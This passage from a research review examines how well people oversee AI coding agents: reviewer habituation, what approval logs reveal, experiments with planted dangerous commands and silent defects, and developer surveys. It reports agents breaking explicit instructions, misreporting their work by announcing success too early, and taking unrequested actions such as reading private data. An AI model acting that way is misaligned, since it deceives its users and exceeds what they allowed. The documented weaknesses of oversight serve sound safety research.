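Projects merge pull requests with long descriptions less often, whatever their topic, and three-quarters of security pull requests have long descriptions. If the other pull requests had the same mix of description lengths, projects would have merged about 66% of them. The gap in merge rates between security and other pull requests would then be 4.6 percentage points instead of 15.8.

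The waiting times need a similar correction. Security pull requests took between 1.2 and 3.5 times as long as other pull requests from the same agent, although the ratio across all agents is 36. Devin's medians were 23.8 hours for security and 7.7 hours for everything else, and Codex's were about four minutes and one minute. Codex wrote roughly two-thirds of the non-security pull requests but only about a fifth of the security ones, so its very fast merges pull down the non-security median. Size also affects the waiting times but doesn't explain all of the difference. Among pull requests with long descriptions, the median was still 16.5 hours for security and 5.7 hours for the rest.

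More comments don't clearly mean closer reading either. The security pull requests changed an average of 5,301 lines, compared with 1,556 for the others. Dividing average comments by average lines changed gives about 0.5 comments per thousand lines for security and 0.6 for the rest. Security pull requests also touched twice as many files and received slightly more comments per file. The counts may include bot comments, since Duma and colleagues found that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agent-written pull requests in this dataset.

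Siddiq and colleagues also identified 634 human-written security pull requests from repositories where agents had done security work. Projects merged 79.2% of these and 83.5% of other human-written pull requests, and the median times to close were 7.00 and 4.41 hours. The gap in merge rates is 4.3 points, compared with 15.8 for agents, and the researchers interpret the difference as extra wariness about agents' security work. Adjusting for length reduces the agents' gap to 4.6 points, almost the same as the human one. The human figures aren't adjusted for length, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits a modest increase in caution about security changes, whoever wrote them, better than a special caution about agents.

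Greater caution doesn't guarantee that reviewers find the mistakes. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used a different list of keywords to select 675 security pull requests from the same dataset. Projects had merged 62% of those with an outcome, almost exactly the share Siddiq and colleagues found. Rabbi and colleagues then scanned the code with Semgrep, a program that looks for known patterns of weakness. About 15% of the pull requests introduced at least one new warning, and projects merged many of these. The scan can't provide a catch rate because a warning doesn't prove that a vulnerability is usable, and over a third of the warnings concerned inefficient text-matching patterns. But it does show that suspect code can still be merged when a pull request is labeled as security work and reviewed more slowly.

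A rejection does not always mean that a reviewer caught a mistake. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected agent-written pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 36% of them. Another 31% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going inactive, and 33% had no visible reason. Security pull requests have a 38.5% rejection rate. If they follow the same pattern, rejections with a clear agent failure make up only about 14% of all security pull requests.

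Merge rates also don't capture some overrides. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 merged pull requests and found that in 15% of them, a reviewer had either asked for changes that the agent then made or corrected the code themselves.

Approval sometimes depends on who proposes the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of how agents fix performance problems, compared 1,059 agent-written and 953 human-written pull requests that the same maintainers reviewed. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans'. Projects merged about 95% of the approved pull requests in both groups. In one project, crewAI, an agent's proposal to delete two lines stalled without approval. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and a colleague approved it within seven minutes. The colleague may have trusted the developer to have tested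 the change, or may have felt more obliged to answer a person.

### Whether reviewers relax with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracks how reviewing changed over seven months among 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 agent-written pull requests in AIDev, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Between the earlier and later periods of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The average number of inline comments (those attached to particular lines of code) fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

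Most of the reviews that didn't approve a change contained only comments, so an approval rate of 30% doesn't mean that reviewers rejected the other 70%. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of 33%, which rises to 50% if they comment only once first. Fewer rounds of comments will therefore raise the rate even if every pull request ends the same way.

Among reviews that either approved or requested changes, the share of approvals also rose, from 71% in the first tenth to 88% in the last. In the later period, 52% of the reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest showed no change.

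Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because reviewers wrote fewer comments as well as approving more often. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely. Comments tended to fall most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most.

The number of comments mostly measures how many problems a reviewer found worth mentioning, but the argument treats it as a measure of inspection. If agents produced 22% fewer problems and reviewers wrote one comment about each, comments would fall by 22% with no change in how carefully anyone read. Approvals would also rise, because reviewers would have less to object to. The agents' makers did release updates during the seven months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality.

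The size of the pull requests hardly changed, so the work wasn't getting easier in that respect. In a statistical model, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence against improving agents as the cause. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, and with a median of 17 reviews per person, the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

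From January to June 2025, approvals of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% to 29.1% of reviews, while approvals of agent-written ones in the same repositories rose, so reviewers evidently weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The human-written group has 6,618 pull requests, the same number Duma and colleagues started with before they removed 1,044 that bots or AI agents had opened. If it is the same set, about a sixth of the group wasn't written by people. That would tend to make the two groups look more alike, so it is unlikely to have created the difference between them. The difference could mean that agents improved, that reviewers grew used to them, or both.

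Other evidence is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict between Yu's results and their own finding that fewer agent-written changes are merged without review. Both can be true, since a project can start looking at every pull request while its reviewers spend less effort on each.

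Habituation and justified trust probably both played a part, but these records can't show how much each contributed. Telling them apart requires measuring how many errors get past reviewers. If reviewers let through no more bad code in later reviews than in earlier ones, they were right to relax. Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers their own approval trend next to data on later defects, which would at least give each reviewer some way to tell whether their trust is justified.

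### Why waiting time says little about attention

Yu and colleagues measure the time from the opening of a pull request to its review, and Siddiq and colleagues measure the time until someone merges or closes it. Neither is the time a person spends reading. If an agent opens a pull request at six in the evening and a reviewer reads it for five minutes at nine the next morning, the recorded wait is 15 hours. If another reviewer starts at once and reads for 40 minutes, the wait is 40 minutes. The first wait is more than twenty times as long, although the first reviewer spent only an eighth as long reading.

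A wait can also include automated tests, a holiday, a queue of other pull requests and the agent's time making corrections. An abandoned pull request may stay open for weeks before someone closes it. Among agents' security changes to configuration and compliance settings, the median time to close was under an hour but the mean was 127 hours, so a small number of very long waits account for most of the total.

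In the repeat-reviewer study, waits grew several times longer while comments and objections fell. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is a more likely explanation than increased attention, with pull requests spending more time in a queue and less time being read.

Agarwal and colleagues report data that give another reason for caution about using waiting time to measure human attention. Between May 2025 and early 2026, the median time to merge an agent-written pull request rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours, as more of them received a human review. But the median for human-written pull requests also rose, from about five hours to eight, with no matching change in how many of them received a human review.

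As with permission prompts, a short wait is more informative than a long one because it limits how long anyone can have spent reading. The typical non-security pull request from Codex closed after about a minute. That is too short for anyone to have read a long change carefully on GitHub, though the developer may have read it in Codex first.

### What users do during a session

Shared session logs show some of that earlier checking. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public repositories, including about 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls. The developers had installed a session recorder from the company Entire and chosen to make their logs public. Claude Code accounts for 69% of the sessions.

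In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to the 5% that Anthropic reported for fairly new users. Much more often, they objected after the agent had finished. Baumann and colleagues found that 45.7% of turns were followed by what they call pushback, meaning that the user corrected the agent, rejected its work, or reported that the result didn't work.

This rate is very different from the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users reject, though the two aren't directly comparable because a turn can contain many actions. Users clearly do much of their correcting in conversation, after the actions have run. That is usually soon enough for a file edit but not for a payment.

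The pushback figure is also rough. A language model labelled the messages. On a sample of 100 that two people had labelled and agreed on, it was right about whether a message was pushback 79% of the time. Pushback also doesn't always involve review. A user who writes "same error, try again" has run the program but may not have read any of the code.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including those in an early version of SWE-chat, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer's objection revealed a problem. In about 90% of these episodes, the result was wasted effort or lost trust, not irreversible damage. The most common problem, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In 23%, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by announcing success too early, which is a particular problem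 for anyone who reviews the summary instead of the code. Because the study relies on developers' objections, it misses cases where they silently discarded the agent's work or fixed it themselves.

SWE-chat shows no sign that users watch more closely when code is more likely to be flawed. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project. This code introduced 0.47 Semgrep warnings per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when the agent and the developer shared the writing. Users pushed back at about the same rate in both kinds of session, although closer attention to the riskier code might be expected to produce more objections. The comparison is rough because the warnings are a weak measure of stakes. A single rule about the configuration of automated builds produced a third of them.

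As in Anthropic's data, users seem to concentrate on plans. The step in which Claude Code presents a finished plan made up 0.1% of tool calls but was the last step before 14.7% of interruptions, perhaps because objecting takes little effort before the agent has changed any code.

Baumann and colleagues report that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. This appears to contradict Anthropic's finding that Claude asks more often than people interrupt on complex tasks. The mix of tasks may explain part of the difference. SWE-chat's 3% is an average over all turns, including many short requests to explain code or save changes. When users asked agents to write code, the agents stopped to ask in 6.8% of turns, though users also interrupted more often on those requests.

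The two studies may also count different things. SWE-chat's examples of clarification come from a tool that presents the user with a set of options. A count based on that tool would miss ordinary written questions at the end of an agent's turn. Baumann and colleagues call the difference from Anthropic's result surprising but don't resolve it. Until someone applies one definition to both sets of sessions, neither result is good evidence about how reliably agents bring important decisions to a person.

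The developers in SWE-chat adopted a new tool early and agreed to publish their work, so they are not typical. Knowing that strangers could read their sessions may also have changed how they behaved. Entire's own repository supplied about 16% of the sessions. The dataset excludes sessions in which the developer gave up and saved none of the agent's work, which means it lacks some of the most complete rejections.

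### What differs inside companies

Private companies may review more or less than public projects do. A company can require a second person to approve every change, which would bring the share of unreviewed code close to zero but wouldn't ensure that anyone reads the code. Companies also have staff whose job includes reviewing, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers. But maintainers often deal with strangers, and may be warier of an unknown contributor's agent than an employee is of a colleague's.

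Companies may also hand more of the work to AI reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) cites industry reports that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments after AI review is turned on. In the 3,109 public pull requests it analysed, projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people. These merge rates neither confirm nor refute the 80% figure, because they don't measure how often people comment.

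The stakes also differ. People who use open-source software usually don't receive a faulty change until the next release, which leaves time for someone to notice it, while a company may send a merged change to its customers within minutes. Many of the riskiest actions, such as altering a live database or paying a supplier, never pass through a pull request, and public repositories contain few examples of them.

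Unlike outsiders, companies have a record of what went wrong. A bank that traced each outage or mistaken payment to the change that caused it could look up who approved that change and how long they took. It could then work out whether its reviewers missed more of the serious errors than of the trivial ones. Public repositories contain later bug fixes but seldom record which bugs hurt anyone or how much they cost.

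## What experiments with planted errors show

Researchers who plant errors for reviewers to find know how many there are, so they can calculate a catch rate. Even a company that traces every outage to the person who approved the change can't do this, because it counts only the errors that someone eventually noticed.

Suppose a company replaces 50 permission prompts over a month with prompts for commands that would delete customer data, and blocks those commands whatever the developers answer. If the developers refuse 20, their catch rate is 40%. An ordinary log with 20 refusals wouldn't show whether the developers had seen 20 dangerous commands or 200. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests for firms that rely on people to approve an agent's actions. If the approvals are only a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the firm's policy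 states.

A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of good actions that reviewers reject. A reviewer who rejects every action catches all the dangerous ones but makes the agent useless.

### One dangerous command in each session

For the experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the test. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt ran nothing dangerous because only the text had changed.

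The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, chance alone leaves little uncertainty about the human figure:

standard error = √(0.136 × 0.864 ÷ 1,053) ≈ 1.06 percentage points

95% confidence interval ≈ 13.6% ± 1.96 × 1.06 points, or about ± 2.1 points

The Wilson method, which is more accurate when a proportion is far from 50%, gives an interval of 11.6% to 15.8%. This interval accounts only for chance variation in which testers took part, not for differences between paid testers and developers at work, or between these commands and other dangerous ones.

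Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other two combinations follow from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both auto mode and a tester to approve each command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed, so the commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to catch. A more careful reviewer might have raised the combined rate further.

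Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue, as Turan models it, would produce this drop, but differences between testers may explain part of it. Testers who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach a 50th, and they may have been poor at catching dangerous commands from the start. Anthropic's post doesn't report how many testers saw the command late or how the study chose when to show it.

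The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the catch rate. The testers weren't working in their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a folder was deleted, and some may have reasonably assumed that a command could do little harm in a test environment. A developer with a week of unsaved work on the machine has much more reason to read the prompt. But the testers may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, and subtler commands would probably have been harder to catch. It is also unclear how closely the testers resemble Claude Code's users. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in the text of the announcement but as paid developers in the chart's caption.

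Anthropic had an interest in a large gap, as it did in its comparison of flagged sessions, and the choice of clearly dangerous commands may have helped to produce one. In its March account of auto mode, Anthropic explained that when the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (the pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user has an advantage over any classifier because they know what they meant, but spotting a clearly dangerous command makes little use of that knowledge.

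The post gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, or for auto mode on the same sessions. If the testers rejected 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a routine one. If they rejected 13.6% of everything, they weren't distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones at all. The lower rate is more likely, because refusing one prompt in seven would make the agent tiresome to use. Auto mode can't have reached 89% by blocking everything, because in the March test on employees' real work it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions.

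These gaps make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often working developers stop dangerous commands. But the rate is so low that the broad finding would hold even if the estimate were far off. If working developers stopped clearly dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them.

### Unrequested actions in a simulated day

Yan planted actions that were merely unrequested, which most people would find less alarming than a clearly dangerous command. The 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in software. Each spent about 11 minutes supervising an AI assistant through the same simulated day as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them.

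One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. They approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions they saw (40.3%), a catch rate of about 60%. They also approved 94% of the necessary actions, a false-alarm rate of about 6%. The difference between the two rates shows that they could tell unrequested actions from necessary ones.

Another group of 35 wrote rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and accessing private information), they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask first, or could never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "allow" for 10 and "never" for 16. When the assistant then asked about unrequested actions, this group approved 133 of 199, or 66.8%.

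| Unrequested action | Approved by people who decided on every action | Approved by people who wrote rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
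| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

The first group's approval rates matched the stakes only loosely. People approved a harmless phone call most often and a public post least often, and they approved a permanent deletion exactly as often as a $12 purchase. With 34 people, a real difference of 10 or even 20 points could easily go unnoticed, but there is no sign that irreversibility made anyone much more cautious.

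The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, which might have led people to examine the remaining ones more closely. The group with rules approved a higher share of its prompts, partly because of who saw them. People who chose "never" for private information received no prompts about it, so the people who answered those prompts were the more willing ones. Even if people had also seen prompts for the actions their rules decided, refusing the 31 that "never" rules blocked and approving the 15 that "allow" rules let through, the approval rate would have been 148 of 245, or 60%, which is 20 points above the other group's.

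Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more for the rule-writing group alone. The later recruitment doesn't explain why that group was worse at blocking unrequested actions, because the gap was slightly larger among the original participants, at 25 points.

The rules settled few decisions in advance. Under an "ask" rule, people decided each time the assistant proposed an action, and they approved most of what it proposed. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, 133 ran because someone approved them. Private information is the clearest example. Both private-information actions in the simulated day were unrequested, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking any requested action. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", though they couldn't know in advance what the assistant would propose.

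Fewer prompts would mainly help people who were tired of answering them, and 18 prompts in a few minutes may not tire anyone. In Anthropic's experiment, the 5% catch rate came after 50 or more prompts. The rules also didn't change the content of the remaining prompts. People saw the same short description of each action as the other group, with no indication that they hadn't asked for it. People who had written rules may have felt protected and relaxed, but Yan's data can't show why they approved more.

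A third group of 44 people answered even fewer prompts, because a model let 8 of the 18 actions through and referred the other 10 to them. Those 10 included all 7 unrequested actions, and people approved 46.1% of the unrequested ones, slightly more than the group that answered all 18 prompts. They took about 12 seconds per decision on average, compared with 8 for the group that answered every prompt and 9 for those who wrote rules. The averages aren't strictly comparable, since the full set contains more easy prompts, but nothing indicates that the extra time improved the answers.

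Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Someone may be glad of a lounge pass, and nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to phone the airport. Yan also asked people beforehand what an assistant should be allowed to do. The rule-writing group later saw 56 actions that matched something they had said it should never do, and approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but it seems unlikely that all 24 approvals were careful judgements. The money, messages and files were imaginary, so people had little to lose by agreeing.

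### Silent defects in working code

Besides seeing a prompt, developers can usually read the code, run it and question the agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) let 36 programmers do all of these. Each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks, in the other two. The programmers were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

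One task was to add up what each gym member owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this error, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained unresolved, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

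Very few of the misses came from doing nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues followed each silent-defect task through the stages that a successful check requires:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
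| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop came between the first two stages, where participants reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In five tasks, the participant's own test exposed the defect, but they didn't recognise it.

The difference between activity and evaluation is clearest in a comparison of the experiment's two rounds. Participants did three tasks, saw their results, and then did three more. A log that only counted extra checks would have shown almost no change, because participants went beyond the supplied checks in 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first round and 91% in the second. But the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they aimed their tests better and interpreted the results more accurately.

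More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones), though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is a reason to doubt that using agents more is enough alone to make people better reviewers, at least on tasks like these.

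A visible failure may make people more alert for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so this is weak evidence and needs a larger test.

### Which traces separate evaluation from activity

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements, heart activity, breathing, typing and cursor movement. If any of these reliably indicated that someone was evaluating the code, a company could measure review without planting errors.

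The simplest traces, time on task and the share of it spent not typing, were the best indicators of whether participants resolved the silent defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on the others. They weren't typing for 62% of the time when they resolved the defect, compared with 43% when they didn't. People may use these pauses to read the code and think about what could go wrong. Cursor speed, cursor distance and keystroke rate didn't separate the two outcomes. The five-minute difference overstates how well time predicts whether someone will find a defect, because people who find one then have to fix it and test the repair.

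Gaze was not a reliable sign of whether someone would fix a defect. Across all participants, people made fewer fixations (moments when the eye holds still) per minute on tasks where they fixed the defect. But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded. The overall difference therefore came from differences between people, not from how hard any one person was looking.

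People can also look longer without reviewing more thoroughly. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, showed 32 software practitioners human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The label led people to fixate on the code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex parts. The length of their saccades, which the researchers used to measure how thoroughly they scanned, hardly changed. The researchers planted faults to make the reviews realistic but didn't score whether people found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

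Physiological measures from a smartwatch didn't indicate effective review. The heart and breathing data didn't distinguish correct code from defective code, or resolved defects from missed ones. They mostly showed participants becoming calmer as the session went on. Brain imaging can detect habituation to security warnings (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020, *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*), but it is impractical to scan people while they review pull requests.

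Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat informative, but mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Participants rated themselves higher on tasks where they had spent more time and run more tests than they usually did. The 16 people with one success and one miss rated themselves 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the success. Differences between people were much less informative because some people give higher ratings in general, so a company that ranked its reviewers by self-rated thoroughness would mostly be measuring that habit.

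In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested lines of code and sometimes made a deliberately wrong suggestion, such as counting down where the program needed to count up. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the planted errors (a correlation of 0.73). Average time before responding was much more weakly correlated with accepting them (−0.26). The first correlation is partly automatic, because someone who accepts nearly everything will accept nearly all the planted errors too. It still shows that acceptance rates can identify careless reviewers when people differ widely in how much they accept.

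### Why the catch rates differ

Catch rates in these experiments range from 14% to 60%. Another experiment, which changed what the prompt showed, helps explain the spread. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one case, the user had said that the auditor should receive only summary totals, but the agent asked to send the auditor a file containing the full invoice data. The agent had copied the data into the file several steps earlier, so nothing in the final request looked wrong.

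| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of items that were wrong | Wrong items stopped | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Yan, deciding on every action | 34 non-programmers | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 36 programmers | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 with visible failures | 39% | No comparable figure |
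| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt linking the action to its history | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 76% | 14% |

Most of the improvement in the last row came from giving reviewers more information. Reviewers stopped 45% of unsafe requests with the short prompt, 57% when they also saw the exact inputs to the agent's tool, and 67.5% when they saw the user's original instruction and a time-ordered log of the earlier steps as well. Organising the same facts around the consequence may have added a little more, but the difference could be due to chance. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the short prompt to 33 with the best one. In this experiment, unlike Yan's, the extra time came with better decisions, probably because reviewers had something relevant to read.

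Rarity probably explains much of Anthropic's low figure. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also appears in trained professionals and is hard to reduce. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention. Permission prompts aren't visual searches, so the size of the effect may differ. But Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of routine ones, while every second request Hossain's volunteers judged was unsafe. Real work is much closer to Anthropic's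 test, so Anthropic's low figure may be more realistic in this respect.

Catch rates also depend on how easy an error is to recognise. In Dissanayake's experiment, 9 of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, but only 1 of 12 fixed one that merged back-to-back gym classes into a single booking. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors of different sizes in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos to test whether experts would notice them. The experts caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, so recognising an error doesn't always lead to a correction.

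The experiments agree more closely on how people see their own oversight. Yan's participants reported high control whichever arrangement they used, including the one that let the most unrequested actions through. Dissanayake's participants were confident about code that was wrong. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements of what a program should do. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both.

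A clearer display can increase misplaced confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent gives its users. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right.

### Reading an approval log in the light of these results

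Anthropic's experiment shows how little an approval rate can reveal about whether reviewers catch dangerous actions. Suppose a developer answers 1,000 prompts, 2 of them for dangerous commands, and rejects 30 of the others. The expected approval rate is 96.97% if the developer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and 96.82% if the developer catches 89%. Nobody could detect that difference in a log, although the higher catch rate stops more than six times as many dangerous commands. Acceptance rates were informative in Hutchison's study because they varied so much between students, but they reveal little when nearly everyone approves about 97% of prompts.

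The log can still help people choose which approvals to recheck first. If catch rates really fall from 17% to 5% over a long session, an approval of a risky command after the 50th prompt is worth rechecking before one from early in the session.

Yan's results mean that an analyst needs to know which rule produced each prompt. The same seven actions had approval rates of 40% and 67% under two arrangements, so a company's approval rate might rise only because people had started to write rules. A count of "ask" rules is also a poor measure of protection, because it measures how many decisions a company has left to people, and people in Yan's experiment approved most of the unrequested actions that reached them this way.

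Code review logs need a different correction. Most of Dissanayake's participants ran extra tests or asked the agent questions and still missed the defect, so this activity isn't good evidence of a careful review. Reading the tests is more useful than counting them. If an agent's change affects refunds and no test includes a refund, nobody has checked the part that matters. A long quiet period before an approval shouldn't count against the reviewer.

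None of these experiments was designed to test whether people catch more errors when the stakes are higher. A company could test this by planting the same unrequested deletion in both a scratch copy of a database and the live one, so that the two errors are equally easy to recognise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 40% and 60%, it would need about 95 planted errors of each kind. If it limited them to 1% of prompts to keep them realistically rare, the test would take about 19,000 prompts, or about 19 working days for twenty developers who each answer 50 prompts a day.

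## What developers say about their own reviewing

Asking developers how they review is far quicker than planting errors among 19,000 prompts. It also shows things that logs don't record, such as why someone approved a command without reading it. The answers are less reliable for measuring how closely people read, and they seem to conflict. Most developers say they take more care when the stakes are higher, but in one survey, those working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers.

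### What 203 developers said about approving actions

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited 124 through social media and referrals, and 79 through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Respondents rated how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. This is nearly the same as asking about unexamined approvals, except that each respondent decides what counts as "close".

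In total, 64% of these developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%). The other types, including destructive commands, fell in between, so at least a fifth of the developers often approve destructive commands this way, by their own account.

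The order gives some support to the idea that people review actions more closely when more is at stake, since a leaked password usually does more harm than a web search. But the highest and lowest figures are only 15 percentage points apart, and much seems to depend on the person. If respondents' answers for each type were independent, at least 84% would have named one or more types they approve without close review. The actual figure is lower because the same people tended to name several, roughly 2.5 to 3.7 types each.

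Skipping a close look is often reasonable, for instance when the agent runs the same harmless test for the tenth time, so the 64% isn't an error rate. The survey also had no question about allow rules, and a developer who has used them to remove most prompts may have few left to approve carelessly.

Developers who say they review code carefully don't clearly review actions more closely. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a real one. If the true figure for the others is 67%, the confidence interval for the careful reviewers runs from about 45% to 74%. Careful code review can't make up for approving actions without close review, because many high-stakes actions,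 such as deleting a database, leave no trace in the code.

Sixty-five respondents worked on safety-critical systems, whose failure could injure someone, harm a patient or disrupt operations. More troublingly, for six of the seven types of action, these developers reported approving without a close look more often than the other respondents did. We would expect the opposite if developers with higher-stakes work reviewed more carefully.

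Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Both results could have innocent explanations. Teams that build medical devices may test everything again before release, so a developer may feel less need to study each prompt. People who work under heavy pressure may hear of more incidents and also click faster. Some respondents may tick more boxes and give higher ratings than others, although the link with incidents remained when the researchers left out those who gave the same answer for every type of action.

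Only 20% of respondents said they log or audit agent actions. This means that most of them have no routine way of finding out where their attention goes, and the figure doesn't show it either. The records often exist anyway. Claude Code keeps session transcripts for a time by default, so many developers probably have a log they never read.

### Autonomy depends more on the developer than on the task

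Before any prompt appears, developers also decide how much to check by choosing how independently the agent may work. Wu and colleagues asked respondents to rate this independence for 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Testing received a 4 or 5 from 53% of respondents, security and compliance work from 39%, and planning from 34%.

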